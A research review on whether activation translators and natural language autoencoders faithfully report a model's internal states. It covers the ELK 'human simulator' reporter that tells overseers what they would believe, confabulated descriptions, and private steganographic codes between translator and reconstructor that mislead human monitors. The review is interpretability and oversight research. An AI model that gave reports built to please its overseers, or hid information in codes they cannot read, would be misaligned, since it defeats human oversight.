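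A correct sentence can come from something the target computed, from input text that the activations still contain, or from the translator's own knowledge. Only what the target computed can be *privileged information*, meaning information available from a model's internals but not from its input and output text. Researchers can separate these sources by changing one thing at a time:

- Remove the activations and give a model the plain text. If it answers just as well, the test didn't require access to the target's internals.
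- Keep the text the same and change the target. If the answer changes, the text can't explain the difference.
- Keep the target the same and change what the translator knows. If the answer changes, some of it came from the translator.

### A baseline that sees only the text

Li and colleagues tried the plain-text comparison on six tasks that earlier researchers had used to show that translators work. In one, the target reads a passage that mentions a country, and the translator has to name the country's currency. For the baseline, the same model read the passage and the question as ordinary text, with no activations and no extra training. These are the average scores:

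| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 64% | 68% |
| LatentQA decoder | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |

Results varied by task. On Llama, the decoder was 7 to 8 points better at naming athletes' positions and sports, while the baseline was 13 points better at naming the country a food comes from. The scoring also put the baseline at a disadvantage, because an answer counted only if it appeared within 20 tokens, and a chat model without the decoder's training often takes longer than that to give its answer.

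The tie on Llama doesn't prove that the decoder ignored the target's computation, since the target may have retrieved the currency by the middle layers and the decoder may have read it there. But a model with the same stored knowledge does equally well without the activations, so the tasks can't show whether this happened. A high score on them shows little more than that information about the input survives in the activations.

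Practical uses of translators need the same comparison. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracle could identify made-up statements from a single activation, but prompting a model also worked well in an informal test.

### Recovering the input from the activations

A translator can answer from the input only if it can recover enough of the input from the activations. To measure how much can be recovered, Li and colleagues trained separate models solely to reconstruct the text, using 8.8 million passages. They then tested these models on layer 15 activations from the six tasks.

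With the activations for every token, the reconstruction was almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping wording. With only the last token's activation, the best score was 13, but the reconstructions often kept the structure of the sentence. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

Li and colleagues gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama model and asked it the original questions. With text rebuilt from all the activations, the Llama model averaged 64%, the same as the LatentQA decoder. It did worse than the decoder on the two athlete tasks and as well or better on the other four. With text rebuilt from one activation, it averaged about 30%. Patchscopes did better under its any-layer rule, but averaged about 10% with one source layer and one insertion layer.

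This shows that a translator could answer these questions by reconstructing the input, but not that the LatentQA decoder does so. Much of the training for Karvonen and colleagues' oracles consists of predicting nearby text, which rewards reconstruction more directly. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* describes this kind of text inversion as the usual objection to any method that reads activations in natural language.

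A translator that works from the input will be wrong whenever the target's internal state differs from what the input suggests. This matters to an overseer even if the overseer doesn't mind how the translator arrives at a true statement, because those are the cases in which the overseer most needs it.

### When the two models know different things

To test whether the answers draw on the target model's knowledge or the translator's, Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a home country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They fine-tuned a target model on 500 biographies and interviews per person but didn't show these to the translator. Then they gave the target only "My name is" and a name, and asked the translator about each attribute.

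They made three versions of the facts. In the plausible version, Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, he comes from France and likes skiing. The fantasy version has people like Gravos Brixuna, who comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. For Llama, the average scores across the six attributes were:

| Facts the target learned | Text only | LatentQA decoder | Patchscopes |
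|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 15% | 33% | 23% |
| Shuffled | 1% | 4% | 12% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The target had learned the fantasy facts, but the translators recovered none of them. When Li and colleagues had the target complete sentences about these people, its accuracy ranged from 50% (board games) to 92% (music).

Patchscopes' 12% on the shuffled facts came mostly from sports and board games, where it scored 24% and 27%. Luck probably explains most of those two scores. Li and colleagues gave an ordinary Llama the same number of attempts without any activations, and it scored 19% on both categories when one correct answer among the attempts was enough.

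On the shuffled facts, the decoder named the country the target had learned 3% of the time and the country from the plausible version 94% of the time. So even when the target had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, the decoder would usually have called him Pakistani. Across all six attributes, its answers matched the plausible facts 40% of the time and the facts the target had learned 4% of the time.

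Li and colleagues conclude that the decoder was relying on its own knowledge, but the target is also a version of Llama and may still link the name with Pakistan after its fine-tuning. They avoided this ambiguity by reversing the experiment. They taught the fantasy facts to the translator and used an ordinary Llama that had never encountered them as the target. The decoder still gave the fantasy answers 27% of the time on average, and Patchscopes 37%, whereas a faithful translator would have scored zero. Some of these successes may have been guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers, but the translator would have been guessing from answers that it had learned and the target had not.

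Scores were no higher when the target had learned the fantasy facts, at 24% for the decoder and 35% for Patchscopes. The comparison is rough because this test used people who were not in the translator's training data. A probe trained on the target's activations scored about the same as the decoder, so the facts may have been hard to extract by any method.

Some information did come from the target alone. In another test, the target read a description of one of the people that ended with "Their name is". Li and colleagues then inserted the target's activations into a model that had learned different facts about the same people. At the last layers, that model produced part of the right name up to 14% of the time, but never the full name. They point out that the target was already about to write the first name, so a closely related model only had to complete that prediction.

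Models describe their own activations better than other models do, but that doesn't prove they are reading privileged information. *Can LLMs Introspect?* attributes the advantage to shared architecture. Reading a model with a copy of itself also makes it harder to tell which of the two the text comes from, because they share most of their knowledge.

The decoder's answer can also come from the question. In an example from Li and colleagues, a decoder read activations from a passage about New Zealand's fifty-cent coin. When the question tentatively named the forint as the currency, the decoder answered that it was the New Zealand dollar, but when the question firmly stated that it was the shekel, the decoder answered that it was the shekel.

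These experiments show that a translator's text can express the translator's own beliefs as if they were the target's, and that the wording may not reveal this. The experiments used 8-billion-parameter models and two early methods, so they don't show whether newer translators have the same problem to the same degree.

### The guarded vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a more general version of this problem that could persist even with a much better translator. They imagine an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted video and approve the actions if the diamond looks safe.

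Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look fine, but the predictor would need to represent the picture and the theft in some form to predict the video accurately. So the developers attach a *reporter*, which takes the predictor's internal state as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

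They train the reporter on cases that people can check, such as clumsy thefts that are obvious on camera. Two very different reporters would do well:

- The *direct translator* gives the answer *T(s)*, which it reads from the predictor's internal state *s*.
- The *human simulator* gives the answer *H(v, a)*, which is what a person would believe after seeing the video *v* and the actions *a*.

| Case | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
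|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe (used in training) | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view (used in training) | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a faked picture | No | Yes |

In every training case, *T(s) = H(v, a)*, so the two reporters have the same training loss and training can't select for the honest one. They differ only when the evidence misleads people, and those are the cases the developers built the reporter to detect.

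Predictable mistakes in the labels further favor the human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 videos and get 10 wrong in a predictable way. The human simulator reproduces all 1,000 labels. The direct translator answers correctly on the 10 mislabeled videos, so it matches only 990 labels and has a higher loss.

The reporter in this story already has access to the predictor's internal state, just as an activation translator has access to the target's, so access alone doesn't solve the problem. A LatentQA decoder learns from answers that o1-preview wrote about an instruction. It could fit this training data equally well by learning to report what the target represents or by learning to reconstruct the instruction and answer as o1-preview would.

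### Why more examples don't settle it

Collecting more labelled videos doesn't fix the problem if the same people label them in the same way, because each new label is another instance of *H(v, a)*, which the human simulator gets right by definition.

Each improvement to the labels lets people check more cases, but some kind of human simulator still fits all of them. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, stage thefts that would fool other viewers, and label the videos truthfully. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would get these videos wrong, but one that imitates a viewer who checks for every trick the operator could have thought of would get them right. AI assistants could help people stage and understand subtler thefts, but a reporter could then imitate the best-informed person with the best assistants. That reporter would still miss a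 theft that relied on physics no human understands.

Training might still favour the direct translator if it penalises complexity, because the direct translator only has to look up the answer, while the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. But looking up the answer gets harder as the predictor's internal state becomes larger and stranger, whereas imitating a person stays equally hard. Christiano and colleagues found counterexamples to every penalty they considered, although they say some of the counterexamples are far from conclusive.

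"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks for a method that works even in the worst case, and it doesn't claim that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove formal versions of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an honest answer as the one most probable according to the model's own beliefs. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, then every model that does as well as possible in training is a simulator of the evaluator. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, training may still produce a simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes in some other situation.

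The result for a perfect evaluator applies only to training that doesn't favour one model over another when both perform equally well. Real training does favour some solutions, such as those that are easier to learn, and the theorem doesn't give the probability that this will favour dishonesty. Friedl and colleagues suggest that interpretability tools could provide feedback on more than a model's behaviour. But if the tool is a translator trained on answers that humans can check, developers first need to know whether that translator is honest.

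### Training without labels

A natural response is to stop training translators on human judgments. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, offered prizes for solutions to the vault problem and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes one family of proposals that would reward a reporter for being useful to a second AI. In the most common version, the second AI uses the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's activations, which is close to the idea behind natural language autoencoders (NLAs).

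This removes the direct reward for saying what a person would believe. If the predictor's activations differ depending on whether the theft is real, a description that mentions the theft could allow a better reconstruction than one that only describes the video. The Center's main objection was that a reporter could encode information in arbitrary word choices instead of in what the words mean.

The reconstruction reward is the same for repeating the input text as for revealing a hidden belief, if both improve the reconstruction equally. NLA training also begins with a warm start on guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 made from the text alone, so the translator first learns to say what a reader of the text would believe. Reinforcement learning can move it towards reporting what the activation contains, but the penalty for drifting from its early language may preserve some of what it first learned,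 and the reward doesn't require every sentence to change.

Zhao and colleagues instead address the translator's own knowledge. Their method first produces a description without access to the question, and a separate model then answers from that description. A person can therefore see whether the description contained the answer or the second model added it. But the description could still come from recovered input text, and their test questions wouldn't reveal this because that text contains the answers.

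### Knowledge placed only in the target

The most direct response to Li and colleagues is to hide information in the target and see whether a translator can find it. Karvonen and colleagues did this, using their own version of the invented-people test because the original data was not public. Their oracles recovered more of the facts than an untrained copy of the model, while the LatentQA decoder in Li and colleagues' shuffled test had barely beaten chance.

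The untrained copy is an imperfect control, because training also teaches an oracle to give short, common answers, which are more likely to be right by luck. A better control is to have different targets read the same text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* does this with models that each conceal a different word, as in the Taboo test. The chat formatting and the user's message were identical within each group of three models. The translator, trained only on the original model, named each model's secret word at 12 to 25% of the positions in this shared text. Because the text was the same, it can't explain why the word changed from one model to the next.

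*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* adds a check for words a translator might mention anyway. It subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's while both read the same text, which should cancel much of what the text contributes. For most of the fine-tuned models, descriptions of the difference mentioned that model's secret word considerably more often than descriptions for the other models did. This is good evidence that a translator can report something only the target has learned.

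Simpler tools can also separate what a model knows from what it writes. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2024) used models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes on the models' activations, especially in the middle layers, usually indicated the correct answer even when the output was wrong.

None of this rules out the human simulator. A translator could learn to read the kind of secrets researchers plant and still infer everything else from the text. Planted secrets may also be unusually easy to read, since narrow fine-tuning can leave strong traces in a model's activations. For the word and gender tests, Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by using secret-keeping models whose fine-tuning data was 90% ordinary chat, but each model still had one simple secret. If a model acquired a goal by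 accident during its main training, an auditor might not have an otherwise identical model without that goal for comparison.

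## Why accurate reconstruction does not make the explanation true

The reconstruction score of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) measures how closely the reconstructed vector matches the original, not whether the description is true. A false description gets a high score if it leads the reconstructor to roughly the right vector, and in practice this happens often.

### How often the descriptions are false

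Researchers call a fluent, specific claim that is false a *confabulation*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for them in descriptions from their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, using ordinary text such as a passage about Korean historical records. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims that a reader could check against the text, sorted them by how specific they were, and judged whether the text supported them:

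| Kind of claim | Example | Supported by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The content concerns records of the Joseon dynasty | about 64% |
| Named entity | The text mentions a Korean figure named Jungjong | about 28% |
| Detail | A supposed quotation from the text | about 24% |

Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For example, the NLA named a collection of Korean royal annals when the passage was about Korean historical records but didn't mention that collection. A reader without the passage would have no reason to doubt the claim, so Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for themes and give a specific claim more weight when it recurs at several tokens.

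These figures cover only claims about the input text, and there are no comparable figures for claims about what a model plans or believes. Šekrst and Geld propose treating the known error rate as a lower bound on the error rate for claims that nobody can check. That is a sensible precaution, but no experiment has shown that uncheckable claims are wrong more often.

The NLAs that outside researchers can download appear to be worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four of them and found that the source text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93% of the checkable claims in their explanations. The researchers used different texts and a different judge model from Anthropic, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

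One of their examples is a text saying that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen NLA's description correctly conveyed that the text was giving someone's real name, but in a single sentence it gave that name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The last two end a little like "Grizzell".

Descriptions like this are still useful. When another model read only the descriptions from the four NLAs, it answered questions about the source texts' topic, sentiment and grammar with 79 to 86% accuracy.

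It is less clear whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, which they take as a sign that reinforcement learning doesn't directly encourage confabulation. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B, and found that false claims and writing defects increased as the reconstruction score rose. An index combining the two correlated with the score at 0.78 to 0.96. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so this doesn't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation. But neither group found that better reconstruction made the descriptions more truthful.

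### Identifying an activation and describing it

A mostly false description can lead back to the right activation because the reconstructor needs only a rough resemblance. For example, another researcher developed an autoencoder independently of Anthropic's. Given an activation from a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, it described Sarah giving away marbles. The details are wrong, but the structure is the same, so a model reading about Sarah's marbles will be in a similar state to one reading about Alice's apples.

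Denamganaï notes that this autoencoder's descriptions led back to the right activation, out of 1,000 candidates, 95.7% of the time. Its developer concluded only that the loop from activation to text and back was working, because simple probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did. To pass this kind of test, a description has to fit its own activation better than it fits 999 others, and most of those come from texts about other subjects, so a description as general as "A girl gives away some objects" could be enough.

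Denamganaï calls this *identification*, or telling which activation a description belongs to. An overseer usually needs *discrimination*, or telling which of several accounts of the same activation is true. NLA training rewards only identification. At each step, the loss compares one activation with the reconstruction from one description, without testing whether a false version of that description would have done as well.

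He tested both abilities with a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 chatbot conversations. To score an account *c* of an activation *h*, he ran it through the reconstructor *R* and measured how closely the result pointed in the same direction as the activation:

*s(c) = cos(R(c), h)*

The score should give the NLA an advantage over a human reader, because it is computed using the activation itself and the network trained alongside the translator.

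In the identification test, each description competed with eight descriptions of other conversations. It won all 320 comparisons.

For the discrimination test, another model rewrote each description to change one claim while keeping nearly all the wording. In one case, it changed "trademark" to "copyright" in a description of a user's question about compliance. Denamganaï kept only the rewrites that a judge model confirmed had changed the meaning. The original description now won 60.2% of the time, averaged over 35 conversations, compared with 50% for guessing. The 95% confidence interval (47.1% to 72.8%) includes 50%, so the result is compatible with no ability to discriminate. Changing two or four claims instead of one made little difference.

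The geometry explains why one false claim matters so little. The rebuilt activation was already about 22 degrees away from the original. Changing one token moved it by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. Treating these small angles as distances on a flat surface, the new error is

*√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees*,

an increase of 0.06. That is also the average increase Denamganaï measured for rewrites with one false claim. Substituting the description of a different conversation increased the error by 23.86 degrees. Lightly rewording the original description, with every claim left intact, increased it by 1.78 degrees, or about 30 times as much as making one claim false.

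There was weak evidence in the other direction. The original explanation won 60.2% of the time against versions with real changes in meaning, slightly more than the 48 to 51% when Denamganaï swapped single words mechanically, without trying to change a claim.

The 60.2% is hard to interpret because Denamganaï had no independent source of true accounts and assumed that whatever the NLA wrote was true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the checkable claims from what appears to be the same NLA were unsupported or contradicted. Many of the comparisons were therefore probably between two false claims, which would pull the result toward 50% even if the reconstructor were good at recognising true claims. A better test would start from claims already verified against the conversation.

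Scoring by cosine may also discard information. Denamganaï trained a small classifier on the reconstructor's output to tell original descriptions from superficially altered ones. The classifier scored 0.903, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the cosine scored 0.533. He has not yet tried the classifier on rewrites with one false claim.

His proposed remedy is to add discrimination to the training objective. A standard loss for this kind of task is

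*max(0, γ − s(c₀) + maxₖ s(cₖ))*,

where *c₀* is a true account, the *cₖ* are false rivals and *γ* is a margin. The loss reaches zero only when the true account beats every rival by at least *γ*. Developers could build such examples for claims about the input text, which they can check. Claims about a model's intentions have no such answer key.

### Starting from false descriptions

If training for reconstruction favoured true descriptions, it should be able to repair a translator that starts out writing false ones. Denamganaï reviews an experiment that tested this, in which two researchers trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B using Anthropic's released code and changed only the descriptions Claude wrote for the warm start.

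For the control, Claude guessed as usual what a model would be processing. For the altered version, Claude had to write false statements related to the text. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages.

The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the finished NLAs' claims about 1,000 new texts, with partial credit for partly right claims. They called a claim that fitted the text "plausible" rather than true because they could not tell whether it was true of the model's computation.

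| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction score after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Reconstruction score after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the reconstruction gap between the two NLAs, but more than 99% of the second NLA's claims were still implausible. It also cut the control's share of plausible claims by almost two thirds. A developer who looked only at the final reconstruction scores would have seen little difference between the two NLAs.

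Most of the reconstruction accuracy may come from a small true part of each description. Even when instructed to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. When the researchers trained another NLA only on the closing paragraph of each description, which is about the last token, it reached 0.67. Claude's false statements may also have varied consistently with the text, so that the reconstructor could learn what each kind of falsehood indicated.

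Two other versions of the experiment were more reassuring. In the first, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start description. The translator learned to repeat the sentence, but stopped within the first 100 of 780 steps of reinforcement learning. In the second, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the wording of each description, which should have been harder to remove. The share of the translator's descriptions that mentioned Carthage fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. At the end, 2 out of 1,000 mentioned it, and neither expressed any affection for it.

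The researchers suggest that training removed these additions because they wasted space. A description could have at most 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help rebuild any particular one. Claude's false statements about the texts survived, presumably because they varied with the text.

This suggests that biases from the warm start are most likely to last if they vary with the text, because they could then help with reconstruction. An opinion that Claude inserts everywhere will probably disappear. But if Claude tends to guess that a model is suspicious whenever a text looks like a test, that guess might well survive whether or not the target model is suspicious. The experiment did not test a bias of this kind.

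The results come from one small and fairly old model, with a fifth as many training documents as Anthropic used for its own Qwen NLA. They also depend on another model's judgment of what is plausible. The NLA for Opus 4.6 makes far more claims that fit the text, despite a reconstruction score of about 0.61 compared with the control's 0.70, so the 7.6% does not indicate how a large model's NLA would perform.

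### Saying which state it is and saying what it does

Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem is worst for the claims overseers care about most. They divide a description into an *identifying* part, which picks out an activation, and a *characterizing* part, which says what the activation does. In their example, a state is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" (the identifying part) and as the model deciding to soften bad news (the characterizing part).

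The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the vector just as accurately from the first half of the explanation alone. If so, deleting the second half would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt vector, and the score could go up or down.

Instead of relying on accurate reconstruction, researchers can test an explanation by intervening on the model's internal states. In an earlier experiment, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their analysis suggested that the model first activated a representation of Texas and used it to reach "Austin". When they replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If Texas had played no part in the computation, the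 replacement would probably not have had that effect.

A reconstruction score can't show whether an explanation is true. For example, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas. If a reconstructor recovered only the reference to Texas from each, the two descriptions would get the same score, even though only the first suggests why Texas came up.

One of Anthropic's experiments seems to count against this argument, because it suggests that the reconstructor has some ability to tell true claims from false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. But the pattern was noisy within individual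 transcripts, and the researchers call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier".

Šekrst and Geld think the test measures closeness to the text instead of truth. On average, true claims are closest to the text, followed by related falsehoods and then unrelated ones, which matches the order of the damage from deleting them. On this reading, a false claim that is close to the text can be worth keeping, which would help explain why the rate of false claims didn't fall during training. Anthropic deleted only claims about the input text, so the test provides no evidence about characterizing claims.

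A stronger objection comes from experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description and used the resulting change in the reconstruction to steer the model. Opus 4.6 had been told in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user had asked for an odd number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steering with the resulting change made the model much more likely to give an odd number. Šekrst and Geld accept that the description had picked out a state with a causal role. But they argue that this state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a disposition toward a certain output, and that the same steering would work in each case.

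Their argument shows that a false account of a state can score as well as a true one, but not how often this happens. If an activation does encode a decision to soften bad news, mentioning that decision may well help to reconstruct the activation, so training would reward a true description. But it would reward a slightly wrong description almost as much. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) similarly found in experiments that training aimed at the reconstruction test did not make explanations faithful.

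Šekrst and Geld recommend that developers report the two kinds of claim in separate fields, mark characterizing claims as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them, and publish the confabulation rate alongside the reconstruction score.

### Naming an influence without its effect

Researchers can check one kind of characterizing claim, that something in the prompt changed the model's answer, by removing that part and asking the question again. Sood used this approach in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed* to test two released NLAs, one for Qwen and one for Gemma.

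Sood put survey questions about opinions to each model twice, once plainly and once with some pressure toward a particular option. The pressure was a short biography of a user who preferred that option, a statement that most people had chosen it, or four earlier questions whose answers all had the same letter. A trial counted as "swayed" if the model changed its answer to the option that the pressure favoured. The NLA described the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model replied. A simple classifier then tried to recover three facts from the words in the description:

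| Fact to recover | Score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Which answer the model gave | at least 0.98 |
| Which option the pressure favoured | 0.81 to 0.92, where measurable |
| Whether the pressure changed the answer | 0.58 to 0.60 |

The last figure is even weaker than it looks, because some answers were more common in swayed trials, and the classifier could do about as well from the answer alone. With the biographies, it scored 0.616 from the answer and 0.601 from the descriptions. With the claim about most people, it scored 0.579 and 0.577.

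Probes trained on the same activations did better, scoring 0.683 and 0.859 on the same two kinds of pressure. Sood concludes that the activations contained the information and the descriptions left it out. The probes may have picked up something less direct, such as the model's uncertainty about the question, since uncertain models are presumably easier to sway. In either case, the activations contained a useful signal that the descriptions lacked.

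The descriptions scored much higher on a second dataset, from 0.83 to 0.92. But that dataset contained only 32 distinct claims, so many trials shared wording, and Sood thinks it was simply an easier test.

To test whether training rewarded the translator for mentioning the influence of the user's opinion, Sood added a sentence to 200 descriptions from each NLA. The sentence correctly stated whether that opinion had swayed the model, stated the opposite, or was about something unrelated. The true sentence helped reconstruction no more than the false one, and both did worse than the unrelated sentence. This fits the idea that the reward does not depend on this information. However, the reconstructor had probably seen few such sentences in training, so it may not have learned to use them.

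Many studies of translators use a judge model to read the descriptions, and Sood intended to do the same. Sood first tested the judge by giving it pairs of descriptions, one from a swayed trial and one from an unswayed trial, and asking it which was from the swayed trial. Every swayed description contained a planted word that appeared in none of the unswayed ones, so a judge that used the word could have scored 100%. Guessing would score 50%. The judge scored 43.0% on descriptions from the Qwen NLA and 70.5% on those from the Gemma NLA, so Sood dropped it from the other experiments.

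The planted-word test is harsh because the judge saw two descriptions at a time and could have noticed the strange word without knowing which kind of trial it marked. Sood acknowledges that this set-up may partly explain the poor result. The judge also did very well when a description named the influence outright. Still, when a judge model reports no sign of an influence, it may have missed one.

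### A reward for more than the average (Flow-NLA)

The most direct attempt to fix the reconstruction reward is Flow-NLA, which Lek and colleagues introduced in the same paper as their measurements of confabulation. They start from the fact that an ordinary reconstructor has to produce a single vector, although many different activations may fit the same description. Its best choice is to point in the direction of their average. For activations and reconstructions of length 1, the lowest expected error for a description *z* is

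*2 − 2‖μ(z)‖*,

where *μ(z)* is the average of the activations that fit *z*. Two descriptions with the same average therefore have the same best possible score, even if one is much more informative.

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but right and left average to zero, just as all four directions do. The lowest expected error is 2 with or without the description, so the translator gets no reward for providing it.

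Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description:

*x = a·h + b·ε*, with *a² + b² = 1*

Here *ε* is random noise, and the reconstructor has to work out which part of *x* is noise. If *x* lies between right and up, the word "horizontal" now settles the matter. The translator's reward is higher when the reconstructor's estimate *ε̂* is closer to the real noise, summed over many noise levels:

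*r(h, z) = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂(x, λ, z)‖² dλ*

The variable *λ = log(a²/b²)* measures how much of the copy is signal. In the example with four directions, the description "horizontal" now scores about log 2, or one bit, the information gained by ruling out half of the possibilities.

Lek and colleagues trained both kinds of NLA on three models and compared them:

| Target model | False or unsupported claims, ordinary NLA | False or unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Writing defects per description, ordinary NLA | Writing defects per description, Flow-NLA |
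|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The descriptions were about as useful as before for answering questions about the source text. Predicting whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification became slightly easier for Gemma and slightly harder for the other two.

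Flow-NLA mainly prevents confabulation from growing. Late in training, its rate of false claims was close to or below the rate after the warm start, whereas the rate for ordinary NLAs had risen. It does much less to reduce the false claims already present at the start. Even in the best case, about six in ten checkable claims had no support in the text.

It is also unclear why the new reward reduces confabulation. The argument about averages shows that the old reward ignores some useful information, which is a different problem from rewarding false claims. Flow-NLA still does not directly reward truth, and Lek and colleagues say that it may reward unsupported wording that helps predict the activation. They also caution that other differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the reduction to the new objective alone.

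The judge model in the Flow-NLA evaluation checked claims only against the source text and skipped claims about hidden computation. An overseer who wants to know why a model acted as it did therefore has no evidence yet that Flow-NLA's answer would be more reliable.

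## Private codes between the translator and the reconstructor

Many false claims in a description survive training because they barely affect the reconstruction. But the reconstructor can also come to depend on a false claim if it and the translator use a word in a sense that only they share. The word is then part of a *private code*. The description still reads as ordinary English, so a person takes the word at face value and is misled.

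### How a code can form

Suppose a target model reads a story in which someone carries a lantern, and its activation encodes the lantern. By chance, the translator writes "mirror" for activations like this slightly more often than for others. The reconstructor learns the connection, so the translator gets a higher reward for writing "mirror" again, as can happen with meaningless strings when there is no warm start. Eventually the reconstructor rebuilds lantern activations accurately from the translator's text, but anyone reading that text would wrongly conclude that the character is carrying a mirror.

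The reconstruction loss can't prevent this, because it is the same with and without the swap. Let *π* be any reversible rule for exchanging words, such as "mirror" for "lantern" and the reverse. If the translator *T* applies the rule to its description of an activation *h* and the reconstructor *R* undoes it, then

*R(π⁻¹(π(T(h)))) = R(T(h))*,

so the rebuilt activation is identical.

Only the warm start and the penalty for drifting from the language learned there favour plain English. If the translator always writes the word *w* at some point in a description, the penalty there is *−β log T₀(w)*, where *T₀(w)* is the probability that the translator gave that word just after the warm start. Suppose the translator uses "mirror" as a code for "lantern". If "lantern" had a probability of 90% and "mirror" 1%, the penalty is 4.6*β* for "mirror" and 0.1*β* for "lantern". But if each had a probability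 of 30%, the penalty is 1.2*β* for either word. The penalty therefore does least to prevent a code where the translator was initially unsure of the right word, which is presumably common for specific details.

The simplest private codes arise between agents that start without any shared language. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes pairs of agents that learned to send each other tokens about their own states. A token from its trained partner raised the probability an agent assigned to the correct state from 0.334 to 0.803. When the researchers paired agents with copies of themselves, communication brought almost no benefit on average. Training had rewarded coordination without specifying which token stood for which state, so each pair had developed its own meanings.

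A natural language autoencoder (NLA) starts with English, which should help prevent private codes. But as Denamganaï points out, its translator trains to communicate with the reconstructor and then has to communicate with a human monitor.

### Tests on large translators

Steganography means hiding information in text that appears to be about something else. To look for it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their NLAs' descriptions, shuffled the bullet points and translated the text into French, all without changing the meaning, and measured how far the reconstruction score fell. If the reconstructor had relied on exact phrases or on the order of the points, the score should have dropped sharply. It fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. The researchers conclude there is little evidence of steganography in their NLAs.

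Two other rewrites did lower the score substantially, perhaps more so late in training. One compressed each description to two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected both drops because these rewrites remove information. The second is still slightly worrying because the reconstructor was apparently getting something useful from claims that a reader would probably discount after noticing the contradiction.

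Paraphrases by an outside model also did little damage to the Qwen NLA that Denamganaï tested. However, about 5% of them did far more damage than the rest, and nothing in their wording distinguished them.

Tests like these are suited to codes that depend on exact wording, but they could easily miss the "mirror" code. A good paraphrase might use "looking glass" and a French translation would use "miroir", but the reconstructor is a language model, so it could well treat both as it treats "mirror". For the same reason, adding a paraphrasing model between the two networks during training would discourage codes based on phrasing but might leave this one intact.

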